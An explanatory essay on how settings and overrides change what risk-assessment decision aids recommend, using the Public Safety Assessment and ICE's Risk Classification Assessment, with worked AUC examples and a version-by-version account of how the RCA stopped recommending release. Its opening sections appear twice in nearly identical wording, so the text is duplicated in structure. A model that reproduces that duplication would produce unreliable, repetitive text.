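# How settings and overrides can defeat the purpose of an AI decision aid, and what oversight still works

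## What is a decision aid, and what can change after it is built?

A decision aid is a system that gives a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. In the United States, judges, parole boards and immigration officers use such systems when deciding whether to detain or release someone. Most of these tools are simple, although people often call them artificial intelligence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most criminal-justice risk tools now in use rely on older statistical methods. They found only one real deployment of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

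A decision aid can stop serving its purpose even if its scoring model never changes. The agency that runs the tool can change the cutoff between low and high risk, or rewrite the rules that turn a risk level into a recommendation. Its staff can also override the tool's recommendations.

### From input to decision

The process starts with inputs, which are facts about a person such as age or past convictions. The software produces a score by giving each fact a number of points or by feeding the facts into a trained model. A cut-off (also called a threshold) is the score at which a case moves from one risk level to the next, say from "medium" to "high". A decision matrix is the table that turns risk levels, and sometimes the criminal charge, into a recommendation. A person then makes the decision, which is an override if it departs from the recommendation.

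"Settings" means everything in this chain that an operator can change without rebuilding the tool: the factors, the points, the cut-offs, the matrix and the list of outputs the software may give. Who controls those settings varies widely between tools, as two American examples show.

### Pretrial release and the Public Safety Assessment

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the trial. The defendant is still legally innocent, and the judge may have only minutes to decide. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) describes the goal of the decision as getting the defendant back to court and keeping the community safe in the meantime, without jailing people unnecessarily.

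The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool for this decision. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records. Only about half of those records were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports courts using the PSA. In the rest, the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The PSA uses nine factors: age and eight facts about the current charge and the person's record. According to the same organisation's *How the PSA Works*, these factors feed three separate predictions: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The first two are scored from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag.

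Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out a points system in tables that anyone can follow. To predict a missed court date, the system gives a defendant 1 point for another pending charge, 1 for a prior conviction, and 2 for one missed court date in the past two years. A defendant with all three has 4 points, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6. A second missed date in those two years would raise the total to 6 points and the score to 5.

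Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts that adopt the PSA from altering the developer's factors, points or conversion to the six-point scale, and even from adding up the points by hand. But local officials write each jurisdiction's matrix, so what follows from a score varies from place to place. The guide lists its advice that the matrix "should never include detention or financial conditions of release" as a best practice rather than a core requirement.

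Local officials also have some say before the PSA reaches a judge. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, a study by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues based on interviews with judges who use the PSA, explains that pretrial officers complete the assessment before the defendant's first court appearance, and that a jurisdiction can exclude certain charges from it.

### Immigration detention and the Risk Classification Assessment

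Immigration detention is civil, not criminal, and its designers did not intend it as punishment. The government holds people so that they attend their immigration hearings and leave the country if ordered to. The Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* (2026) puts the average number of people in US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) custody at 66,000 a day as of July 2026.

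The law requires ICE to detain some groups, such as people with certain criminal convictions. For others, ICE can choose to detain them, release them, or release them on bond. A person ICE chooses to detain can ask an immigration judge to reconsider at a bond hearing. Those judges are not independent of the government, because they work for the Department of Justice and the executive branch can fire them (Villagran 2026, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*). Since July 2025, ICE has claimed that detention is mandatory for anyone who entered the country illegally, even years ago. More than 500 federal judges have ruled against that reading of the law, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review it. If ICE wins, a recommendation to release could make a difference for far fewer people.

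ICE built the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) for the discretionary cases, although officers also run it on many of the mandatory ones. ICE piloted it in 2012 and had it running nationwide by January 2013. Evans and Koulish obtained its rules and scoring tables through a public-records lawsuit, and their paper *Manipulating Risk* (2020) is the source of most of what outsiders know about how it works. An officer first asks about "special vulnerabilities" such as serious illness or pregnancy. The software then checks whether detention is mandatory. Next it adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and points for flight risk, mostly from interview answers, and converts each total to a low, medium or high level. In the version the paper describes, a set of rules combined the two levels into one of four outputs: release, detain with the possibility of bond, detain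 without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which refers the case to a supervisor without a recommendation. The officer records whether they agree with the output, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

With 178 data fields, by the count of DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), an audit by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, the RCA looks far more elaborate than the PSA. It is still a points system. The larger difference is in who controls it:

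| Link in the chain | PSA | RCA |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Pretrial officers, from court and criminal records | ICE officers, from databases and an interview |
| Factors and points | Arnold Ventures; courts may not alter them | ICE |
| Cut-offs | Arnold Ventures for the six-point scale; local officials for how the matrix groups the scores | ICE |
| Decision matrix and permitted outputs | Local officials | ICE |
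| Final decision | Judge | ICE supervisor, then an immigration judge if the person asks for a hearing and is eligible |

No outside developer keeps any part of the RCA fixed. Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of its scoring rules in records from the 2012 pilot to 2015. ICE was still using the tool in fiscal year 2023, but the office responsible for overseeing it had disbanded in January 2017 and ICE had not named another, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, a summary of a 2024 audit.

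### Why a check of accuracy can miss a change of settings

When researchers validate a risk tool, they usually report its AUC ("area under the curve"). For a tool that predicts missed court dates, this is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools.

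Researchers like the AUC because it does not depend on any particular cut-off, but this also means it does not measure how well a decision aid works at the cut-off in use.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from 1 to 6, with 250, 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 people at the six scores. If all of them were released, 140 would miss court, with 10, 20, 30, 30, 30 and 20 of them at the six scores. (These figures are invented.) The risk of missing court rises with each score, from 4% at score 1 to 40% at score 6, and the AUC is 0.72, near the top of the range for real pretrial tools. The agency then chooses the score at which detention begins.

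| Tool recommends detention from | People it would detain | Of these, would have missed court | Of these, would have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 5 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Score 4 | 300 | 80 | 220 |
| Score 3 | 500 | 110 | 390 |

The AUC is 0.72 in every row because the scores, and therefore the ranking of people, stay the same. A validation report written for the first row would be equally true of the third. Yet in the third row the tool recommends jail for half of the people it assesses, more than three times as many as in the first. Calibration, the other common check, would not change either. It measures whether, for example, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% fail.

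In real data, outcomes such as missed court dates exist only for people who were released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If judges followed the recommendations in this example, an evaluator could compute the AUC only for the people released, and would get 0.67 under the most lenient cut-off and 0.59 under the harshest. The lower figure would make it look as though the model had got worse at ranking people, when only the cut-off had changed.

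Changing a tool's points or factors reorders the people it scores, so a new validation could detect the change, if somebody runs one. For the RCA, there may be no earlier validation to rerun. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind its choice of factors and weights and received no documents showing where they came from. Rewriting the matrix changes the recommendations but not the scores, so an AUC computed on the scores cannot detect it. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) documents such a change in 2017, when ICE removed release from the recommendations the RCA could give.

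This arithmetic doesn't depend on where the score comes from. A machine-learned model that outputs a probability still needs a cut-off, and the same table would apply. A language model that writes "recommend detention" with no visible score is a harder case, because there may be no separate cut-off to inspect. Research on points systems cannot settle how far its lessons apply to such a model.

### What the tool is for

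Judging whether a change of settings defeated a tool's purpose requires knowing what that purpose was. A tool's intended function is what officials publicly adopted it to do. They may have stated it in a statute, in design documents or in current policy, and these sources do not always agree.

Statutes tend to contain little on the subject. California's Senate Bill 10 of 2018 would have abolished cash bail and required counties to use a "validated" risk tool, but voters rejected the law in 2020 before it took effect. The RCA came from a 2009 review of immigration detention, known as the Schriro Report after its author, rather than from a statute. Koulish (2018), in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, reads the report as proposing risk assessment to remedy over-detention by identifying the people who were really dangerous, making decisions more uniform and moving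 more people into alternatives such as supervised release. Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, likewise write that the tool "was intended to curb detention rates".

ICE has given a different account of the RCA's purpose. In its reply to the DHS inspector general's 2015 audit, the agency said the principal goals were consistency and transparency in detention decisions, and a better fit between field offices' decisions and "ICE policies and priorities". Settings that push recommendations towards detention work against the RCA if it existed to reduce needless detention, but they may serve its purpose if it existed to make field offices follow headquarters.

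I would not expect a technical test to resolve this, because a cut-off is a value choice.

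## What is a decision aid, and what can change after it is built?

A decision aid is a system that gives a score or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. In the United States, judges, parole boards and immigration officers use such systems when they decide whom to keep in custody and whom to release. Most of these tools are simple, although people often discuss them as artificial intelligence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most criminal-justice risk tools now in use rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one real deployment of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

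A decision aid can stop serving its purpose even if its scoring model never changes. The agency that runs the tool can change the cutoff between low and high risk, or rewrite the rules that turn a risk level into a recommendation. Agency staff can also overrule the recommendation.

### From input to decision

The inputs are facts about a person, such as age or past convictions. The software turns them into a score, either by giving each fact a number of points or by feeding the facts into a trained model. A cut-off, or threshold, is the score at which a case moves from one risk level to the next, such as from "medium" to "high". A decision matrix is a table that gives a recommendation for each risk level, sometimes also taking into account the criminal charge. A person then makes the decision, which is called an override if it differs from the recommendation.

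"Settings" means everything in this chain that an operator can change without rebuilding the tool: the factors, the points, the cut-offs, the matrix and the list of allowed outputs. Who controls these settings varies widely between tools, as two American examples show.

### Pretrial release and the Public Safety Assessment

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused, who is still legally innocent, goes home or waits in jail for trial. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) write in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* that this decision aims to get the defendant back to court and keep the community safe in the meantime, without jailing people unnecessarily.

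The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool for this decision. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records. Only about half of those records were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports courts using the PSA, because in the rest the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. The PSA uses nine factors, which are the person's age and eight facts about their current charge and record. According to the initiative's *How the PSA Works*, these factors are used to predict separately whether the person will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. The first two predictions are scored from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag.

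Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) describes a points system, with tables that let anyone follow the arithmetic. To predict a missed court date, the system gives a defendant 1 point for having another charge pending, 1 for a prior conviction, and 2 for one missed court date in the past two years. A defendant with all three has 4 points, which convert to a score of 4 out of 6. A second missed date in that period would raise the total to 6 points and the score to 5.

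Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbids courts that adopt the PSA from altering the factors, the points or the conversion to the six-point scale, and even from adding up the points by hand. But each jurisdiction writes its own matrix, so what follows from a given score varies from place to place. The document lists its advice that the matrix "should never include detention or financial conditions of release" as a best practice, not a core requirement.

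Local officials also have some say over which cases are assessed. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, a study by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues based on interviews with judges who use the PSA, explains that a jurisdiction can exclude certain charges from the assessment, which pretrial officers complete before the defendant's first court appearance. The judge then decides, often making dozens of such decisions in a single session.

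### Immigration detention and the Risk Classification Assessment

Immigration detention is a civil measure meant to make sure that people attend their immigration hearings and leave the country if they lose, not to punish them. Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* (2026) puts the average daily number of people in the custody of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) at 66,000 as of July 2026.

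The law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain criminal convictions. ICE can choose whether to detain others, release them, or release them on bond. People it chooses to detain can ask an immigration judge to reconsider at a bond hearing. Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, points out that these judges are not independent of the government, since they work for the Department of Justice and the executive branch can fire them. Since July 2025 ICE has claimed that detention is mandatory for anyone who entered the country illegally, even years ago. Villagran counts more than 500 federal judges who have ruled against that policy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review it. If ICE wins, a recommendation to release could make a difference for far fewer people.

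ICE built the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend who stays in custody, piloted it in 2012, and had it running nationwide by January 2013. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained its rules and scoring tables through a public-records lawsuit, and much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from their paper, *Manipulating Risk*. An officer first asks about "special vulnerabilities" such as serious illness or pregnancy. The software then checks whether detention is mandatory. Next it adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and points for flight risk, mostly from interview answers. It converts each total to a low, medium or high level. In the versions Evans and Koulish describe, rules combined the two levels into one of four outputs: release, detain with the possibility of bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which makes no recommendation.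 The officer records agreement or disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

With 178 data fields, by the count of DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), an audit by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, the RCA looks far more elaborate than the PSA. It is still a points system. The larger difference is in who controls it:

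| Link in the chain | PSA | RCA |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Pretrial officers, from court and criminal records | ICE officers, from databases and an interview |
| Factors and points | Arnold Ventures; courts may not alter them | ICE |
| Cut-offs | Arnold Ventures for the six-point scale; local officials for how the matrix groups the scores | ICE |
| Decision matrix and permitted outputs | Local officials | ICE |
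| Final decision | Judge | ICE supervisor, then an immigration judge if the person is eligible for a hearing and asks for one |

No outside developer keeps any part of the RCA fixed. Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of its scoring rules, some from the 2012 pilot, in the records they obtained. ICE was still using the tool in fiscal year 2023, but the office responsible for overseeing it had disbanded in January 2017 and ICE had not named another, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, a summary of a 2024 audit.

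### Why a check of accuracy can miss a change of settings

Researchers who validate a risk tool usually report its AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a tool that predicts missed court dates, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools.

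Researchers like the AUC because it does not depend on a particular cut-off, but for the same reason it does not show how changing the cut-off affects a decision aid's performance.

In a hypothetical example, a tool scores 1,000 people from 1 to 6, with 250, 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 people at the respective scores. If all of them went free, 140 would miss court, with 10, 20, 30, 30, 30 and 20 of them at scores 1 to 6. The risk therefore rises with each score, from 4% at score 1 to 40% at score 6, and the AUC is 0.72, near the top of the range for real pretrial tools. The agency then chooses the score at which detention begins.

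| Tool recommends detention from | People it would detain | Of these, would have missed court | Of these, would have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 5 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Score 4 | 300 | 80 | 220 |
| Score 3 | 500 | 110 | 390 |

The AUC is 0.72 in every row because nobody's score has changed, so the ranking of people is the same. A validation report written for the first row would be equally true of the third, yet in the third row the tool recommends jail for half of the people it assesses, more than three times as many as in the first. Calibration, another common check, would not change either. It measures whether people with a predicted risk of 10% fail about 10% of the time.

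In real data, outcomes such as missed court dates are available only for people who were released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If judges followed the recommendations in this example, an evaluator could compute the AUC only for the people released, and would get 0.67 under the most lenient cut-off and 0.59 under the harshest. Switching from the most lenient cut-off to the harshest would therefore make the model look worse at ranking people, even though only the cut-off had changed.

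Changing the points or factors reorders people, so a new validation could detect the change if somebody ran one. For the RCA, there may be nothing to compare that validation with. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of factors and weights and received no documents showing where they came from. Rewriting the matrix leaves every score unchanged, so no AUC computed on the scores could detect it. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) documents one such change, in which ICE removed release from the recommendations the RCA could give in 2017.

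This arithmetic does not depend on where the score comes from. A machine-learned model that outputs a probability still needs a cut-off, and the same table would apply. A language model that writes "recommend detention" directly, with no visible score, is a harder case because there may be no separate cut-off to inspect. We cannot determine from research on points systems how far its lessons apply to such a model.

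### What the tool is for

Judging whether a change of settings defeated a tool's purpose requires knowing what that purpose was. A tool's purpose, or intended function, is what officials publicly adopted it to do. They may have stated it in a statute, in design documents or in current policy, and these sources do not always agree.

A statute may give little detail about the tool it requires. California's Senate Bill 10 of 2018 would have abolished cash bail and required counties to use a "validated" risk tool, but voters rejected the law in 2020 before it took effect. The RCA grew out of a 2009 review of immigration detention, the Schriro Report. Koulish (2018), in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, reads that report as proposing risk assessment to remedy over-detention by identifying the people who were really dangerous, making decisions more uniform and moving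 more people into alternatives such as supervised release. Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, likewise describe the tool as meant to lower detention rates.

ICE has described the RCA's purpose differently. In its reply to the DHS inspector general's audit, published in 2015, the agency said the RCA's principal goals were consistency and transparency in detention decisions, and a better fit between field offices' decisions and "ICE policies and priorities". Settings that push recommendations towards detention work against the RCA if its purpose was to reduce needless detention, but they may be consistent with its purpose if that was to make field offices follow headquarters.

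Where to set the cut-off is a value choice, so no technical test can settle it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the selection of a threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter". In the example above, moving the cut-off from score 5 to score 3 puts 350 more people in jail, of whom 60 would have missed court and 290 would have turned up. Statistics can provide those numbers, but people have to judge whether preventing 60 people from missing court justifies jailing 290 who would have turned up.

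Officials may also be entitled to change the cut-off. A new government may have won office by promising stricter or gentler enforcement. Capacity can also force a choice. At the time of the 2015 audit, ICE was tracking more than 1.8 million people in removal proceedings and had money for 34,000 beds, so someone had to decide whom to detain. Leaving a cut-off where it is isn't neutral either, because whoever first set it also made a value choice. A private philanthropy made that choice for the PSA's six-point scale.

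This freedom has limits. Evans and Koulish argue that the Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention because it rests on flight risk and danger, and that a tool that recommends detention for other reasons is unlawful. On that view, a government can decide how much risk it will tolerate, but it cannot relabel another ground for detention as risk.

### When a change is quiet

A lawful, even sensible, change of settings can still do harm if people keep interpreting the output as they did before. The change is quiet when nobody tells the people who rely on the output, review it, or have cases affected by it.

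Evans and Koulish found that factors that once produced a "medium" danger level in the RCA later produced a "high" one. A supervisor who sees "high" on the screen needs to know that the same record would have been rated "medium" a year or two earlier. The supervisor can't learn this from a notice that only reports that headquarters has updated the scoring.

Some people may also be told about a change while others are not. ICE sent its officers memoranda about major changes to the RCA. Immigration judges, who review ICE's detention decisions, do not see the tool's results, and neither do detainees or their lawyers. When the researchers first asked for the scoring rules, the department replied that it had no such records. That is hard to reconcile with either account of the RCA's purpose, since ICE itself had listed transparency among the tool's main goals.

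## How did ICE's risk tool stop recommending release?

ICE removed "release" from the RCA's possible recommendations in June 2017. The recommendation had been rare from the start. Evans and Koulish obtained ICE figures from early 2013 for the first weeks after the national rollout. In those weeks, the RCA recommended release for 0.8% of the people it assessed, detention with bond for 33%, and detention without bond for 47%. The other 20% got "supervisor to determine".

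Between 2012 and 2017, ICE changed the severity it assigned to offences and the tool's points, cut-offs, matrix and list of outputs. Evans and Koulish write that release became "harder and harder to get", which is true for most people with a criminal record. But ICE made release easier to get in 2014 for people without a record, and it stayed easier for those who had been in the country for some years until the tool stopped recommending release altogether.

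### From arrest to recommendation

Evans and Koulish rebuilt the tool's logic from the business rules behind its first version, the training course for officers, and a spreadsheet of scoring rules. They have posted all three online.

The officer first goes through ICE's list of eleven special vulnerabilities, including infirmity from old age, being a child's main carer, and having survived torture. A vulnerability carries no points, but it rules out a recommendation to detain unless the law requires detention or the person has come back after an earlier removal. In the 2012 version, a vulnerable person with two low risk levels got "release", and any other vulnerable person got "supervisor to determine".

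The check for mandatory detention comes next. For someone without a removal order, the software checks the immigration charges in the document that opens the case, not the person's convictions. A person with a conviction that could trigger mandatory detention therefore passes this check if ICE has not included it in the charges. If any charge is on the software's list of mandatory detention charges, the RCA recommends detention without bond, whatever the risk scores. The list contained at least one mistake, the charge of violating a protection order, which Congress had left out of the mandatory detention law. Evans and Koulish think the error may have affected thousands of people.

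During 2013 ICE extended automatic detention to everyone in expedited removal, a fast procedure in which an immigration officer can order a deportation without a hearing. Until then, risk scores had determined the RCA's recommendations for these people. In a random sample that Koulish and Evans analysed, more than 54% of the people ICE detained were either in expedited removal or had returned after an earlier removal, so for most detainees the scores had little or no influence on the recommendation.

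To calculate the public safety score, ICE assigned each offence code in the FBI's crime database a severity worth 2 points (low), 4 (moderate), 6 (high) or 7 (highest). The software adds points for the charge that brought the person to ICE's attention and for their most serious other conviction, then smaller amounts for the rest of their record. Older convictions count for less, with a moderate offence falling from 4 points to 1 over fifteen years but a high-severity offence only from 6 to 5. Officers add points by hand for violent-crime warrants, past escapes, breaches of supervision and gang membership. The score counts "dropped" charges but not "dismissed" ones, and ICE's documents do not explain the difference.

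A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence scores 7 points, as many as kidnapping or intentional homicide, although ICE's own severity table rated drunk driving and domestic violence as low in 2012. Evans and Koulish see this as evidence that the score was never purely about danger. They point out that the RCA drops the extra points and uses the ordinary severity when it recommends how secure a detainee's housing should be. But a designer could reasonably score the two decisions differently, because a drunk driver is much less dangerous in a locked dormitory than on the road, though 7 points may still be far too many.

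The flight-risk score can go below zero because ties to the community subtract points. The 2012 version subtracted 2 points for having a US citizen spouse or child, and 1 point each for living with close family, six months at the same address, a work permit and a lawyer. It added 2 points for having no stable address and 5 for three or more "voluntary returns", in which a person leaves without a formal removal order.

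If the matrix gave detention with bond, the software also proposed a bond of $1,000 for every point in the two scores combined. Someone with 12 public safety points and a flight-risk score of −5 would get a proposed bond of $7,000.

The supervisor sees the two risk levels and the recommendation, and can open the factors behind them but does not have to. A supervisor who rejects a recommendation must write down why. When the tool returns "Supervisor to determine," there is no recommendation to reject, so the supervisor need not explain the decision.

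### Three versions of the matrix

The table below combines the cut-offs and matrices that Evans and Koulish reconstructed for the three main versions. It applies to people who had no special vulnerability or final removal order and whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

| | July 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety points for low / medium / high | 0–4 / 5–11 / 12 and up | 0–3 / 4–8 / 9 and up | 0–3 / 4–8 / 9 and up |
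| Flight-risk points for low / medium / high | −5 and below / −4 to 1 / 2 and up | −2 and below / −1 to 2 / 3 and up | 1 and below / 2 to 8 / 9 and up |
| Low public safety risk, low flight risk | Release | Release | Release |
| Low public safety risk, medium flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Release | Supervisor to determine |
| Low public safety risk, high flight risk | Detain with bond | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
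| Medium public safety risk, low flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
| Medium public safety risk, medium flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain without bond |
| Medium public safety risk, high flight risk | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
| High public safety risk, low flight risk | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
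| High public safety risk, medium flight risk | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High public safety risk, high flight risk | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

In 2012 the harshest recommendation in this matrix was detention with a bond. By 2015 five of the nine combinations led to detention without bond. In every version three combinations led to "supervisor to determine", although not always the same three, and the share of cases with that result stayed at about 22%.

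How easy release was to get depended on the matrix and on the points and cut-offs that determined each person's row. The 2012 matrix recommended release for people with two low levels, but Koulish and Evans count only 2,101 such cases among the 170,437 from the first version, or 1.2%. The RCA recommended release in only 1,491 of those, largely because mandatory detention laws covered many of the rest.

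A low flight-risk level was the hard requirement to meet. For example, a man with no criminal record who had lived for a year with his American wife scored −2 for the marriage, −1 for living with family and −1 for the stable address. His total of −4 was medium risk, so the RCA made no recommendation. He needed one more tie, such as a lawyer, to reach −5 and be recommended for release.

### January 2014: harsher on records, gentler on everyone else

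ICE's first big revision of the tool changed the settings for offence severity, points, cut-offs and the matrix all at once. ICE told field offices that the revision should reduce the number of overrides.

ICE first changed how the tool rated the severity of offences. It moved drug possession (except marijuana), prostitution and indecent exposure from low to moderate, which doubled the points for a recent conviction from 2 to 4. It lowered the severity of petty theft, illegal re-entry, bad cheques and several business offences. The points for each severity level stayed the same, so anyone who checked only that scale would have found no change.

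ICE also lowered the public safety cut-offs. The top of the low range went from 4 points to 3, and the high range began at 9 points instead of 12. This could raise people's risk level even if their points hadn't changed. For example, two old drunk-driving charges scored 11 points together if neither was the reason for the current arrest. That score was at the top of the medium range in 2013 but in the high range in 2014.

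The severity list and the cut-offs have to be read together. In 2012, one recent conviction for petty theft scored 4 points, which was a low level. Under the new cut-offs, 4 points would have been medium, but ICE had lowered petty theft to 2 points, so the person's level stayed low.

The revision made the scoring of flight risk more lenient. ICE raised the value of several community ties to 3 points each and made it easier to be rated low risk. It also raised the penalty for earlier absconding or a breached bond, but only from 1 point to 2. The man living with his American wife now scored −9 instead of −4. His flight risk was low, and the RCA recommended releasing him.

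The 2014 RCA was also more likely to recommend release for people without a record than the tool ICE had launched. Under the new matrix, low public safety risk with medium flight risk led to "release" instead of "supervisor to determine", and low public safety risk with high flight risk went to the supervisor instead of leading to detention with bond. The share of cases rated low on both risks rose from 1.2% to 5.0%. For people with a high public safety risk and a medium or high flight risk, the tool no longer recommended bond.

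### One drug conviction under each version

To see the effect on people with a minor record, suppose a woman has one conviction for possessing cocaine, less than five years old, and nothing else on her record. She came to the United States well before 2014, lives with her American husband, and has been at the same address for years. She has a work permit and a lawyer.

Her scores matter only if the drug was not marijuana and ICE has not charged her as deportable for the drug offence. ICE left marijuana out of the 2014 increase, and a deportability charge for the offence would make her detention mandatory. ICE's training course uses a similar case, in which the RCA rates a person with a possession conviction as a low risk to public safety but still recommends detention without bond because the law requires it.

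Her flight risk is low in every version, so only the public safety score can change her recommendation. In 2012 her ties score −6 and a history of drug use adds 1, for a total of −5, just inside the low range. The same facts give −10 in 2014 and at most −2 in 2015, when any score up to 1 counts as low.

In 2012 the conviction scores 2 points, so her public safety level is low and the RCA recommends release. In January 2014 her record is unchanged, but the same conviction scores 4 points. That raises her level to medium, and the RCA gives "supervisor to determine".

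It took two edits to produce this result, and neither would have done it alone:

| | Low range is 0–4 (2012 cut-off) | Low range is 0–3 (2014 cut-off) |
|---|---|---|
| Possession scores 2 (2012 severity) | Low, release | Low, release |
| Possession scores 4 (2014 severity) | Low, release | Medium, supervisor to determine |

A reviewer who tested either the new severity list or the new cut-offs alone would have found that she still got a release recommendation. She loses it only under the complete 2014 settings, so a log of individual changes is a poor guide to what a revision does.

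In 2013, a supervisor who wanted to detain her had to reject a release recommendation and write down a reason. A year later, after the change, the tool recommended neither release nor detention, so the same supervisor could detain her without giving a reason.

After the February 2015 change, she still scored 4 points and still got "supervisor to determine". If her conviction had passed its fifth anniversary between then and June 2017, her score would have dropped to 3 points, back in the low range, and the RCA would have recommended release. From June 2017, the RCA no longer recommended release for anybody, regardless of age, record or family.

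### February 2015: the date of entry becomes "flight risk"

In November 2014, President Obama announced new priorities for immigration enforcement under the slogan "felons, not families". They covered alleged gang members and people with serious criminal records, but also people who had recently crossed the border. ICE rewrote the RCA to match these priorities.

Most of ICE's changes were to the flight-risk score. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and abusing a visa added 7. ICE removed most of the old factors. Having a lawyer, a work permit or a pending application for immigration benefits no longer lowered the score, and a breached bond or a history of absconding no longer raised it.

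ICE's guide to the update, which Evans and Koulish reproduce, lists the usual recommendation for each priority group. For people outside all the priority groups, it lists release, with a note that they "will receive low safety and low flight risk scores". That reads as though ICE chose the recommendation first and then set the points to produce it.

The arithmetic supports this reading. After the rewrite, community ties could not move a recent entrant or a visa abuser down a risk level. They could take at most 5 points off a person's score: one each for living with close family, a stable address, military service, a US citizen spouse or child, and property. (Evans and Koulish count six, but the sixth is for people who have no citizen spouse or child.) With all five ties, a recent entrant's score falls from 14 to 9, the lowest score in the high range, and a visa abuser's falls from 7 to 2,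 the lowest in the medium range.

Newcomers tend to have fewer ties, which is a reason to treat recent arrival as a sign of flight risk, but the RCA already measured those ties directly, and ICE had just made them count for less. The fixed date is also hard to defend as a measure of risk. Someone who crossed the border on 31 December 2013 scored 0 for date of entry, while someone who crossed two days later scored 14. A person who entered in February 2014 was still a "recent" entrant in the autumn of 2016, more than two and a half years later. A fixed date makes sense if the aim is to pick out the people named in a policy, but a measure of newness would count months since arrival.

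Scores rose sharply for people on the wrong side of that date. Suppose a man crossed the border in March 2014 and moved in with his American wife, and ICE put him in ordinary proceedings rather than expedited removal. In December 2014 he would have scored −9, and the RCA would have recommended release. In March 2015 he would have scored 11 and been rated a high flight risk, and the RCA would have left the decision to the supervisor. If he also had the cocaine conviction from the earlier example, it would have recommended detention without bond.

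The reconstruction is not perfect here. Evans and Koulish assign 7 points to people with a removal order from before 2014 whom the government had already removed once. In their later article, they assign the 7 points to people with a removal order from 1 January 2014 or after. ICE's guide lists orders issued after that date as a medium flight risk, which fits the later article better.

The public safety score changed less, with some offences scoring lower and others higher. ICE created a "lowest" severity worth 0 points and put most traffic offences in it. In 2014, two recent traffic offences had been enough for a medium level. These included driving without a licence, which was hard to avoid for people in states that refused them one. From 2015, these offences added no points. ICE also added drug dealing and weapons offences to the special list that scores 7 points.

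The points for gang membership changed more erratically than those for any other factor. It scored 7 points in 2012, 5 in 2014 and 9 in 2015, and those 9 points alone produced a high public safety level and a recommendation to detain without bond. Officers could count evidence as thin as a tattoo, a tip from an untested informant, or two arrests in the company of gang members. One of ICE's training examples describes a man who belonged to a gang in his teens and had since distanced himself to support his siblings, and the instructions give him the same points as an active member.

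ICE also both loosened and tightened its separate tables for people with removal orders. In 2014 it changed the recommendation from "detain" to "supervisor to determine" for people it had ordered to leave who were still in the country, if they had a low public safety level and a high flight risk. It reversed that change in 2015. For people who had left and returned, ICE loosened the rules in both years. From 2014 a special vulnerability could spare them an automatic recommendation to detain unless their public safety level was high, and from 2015 it could do so even if it was high.

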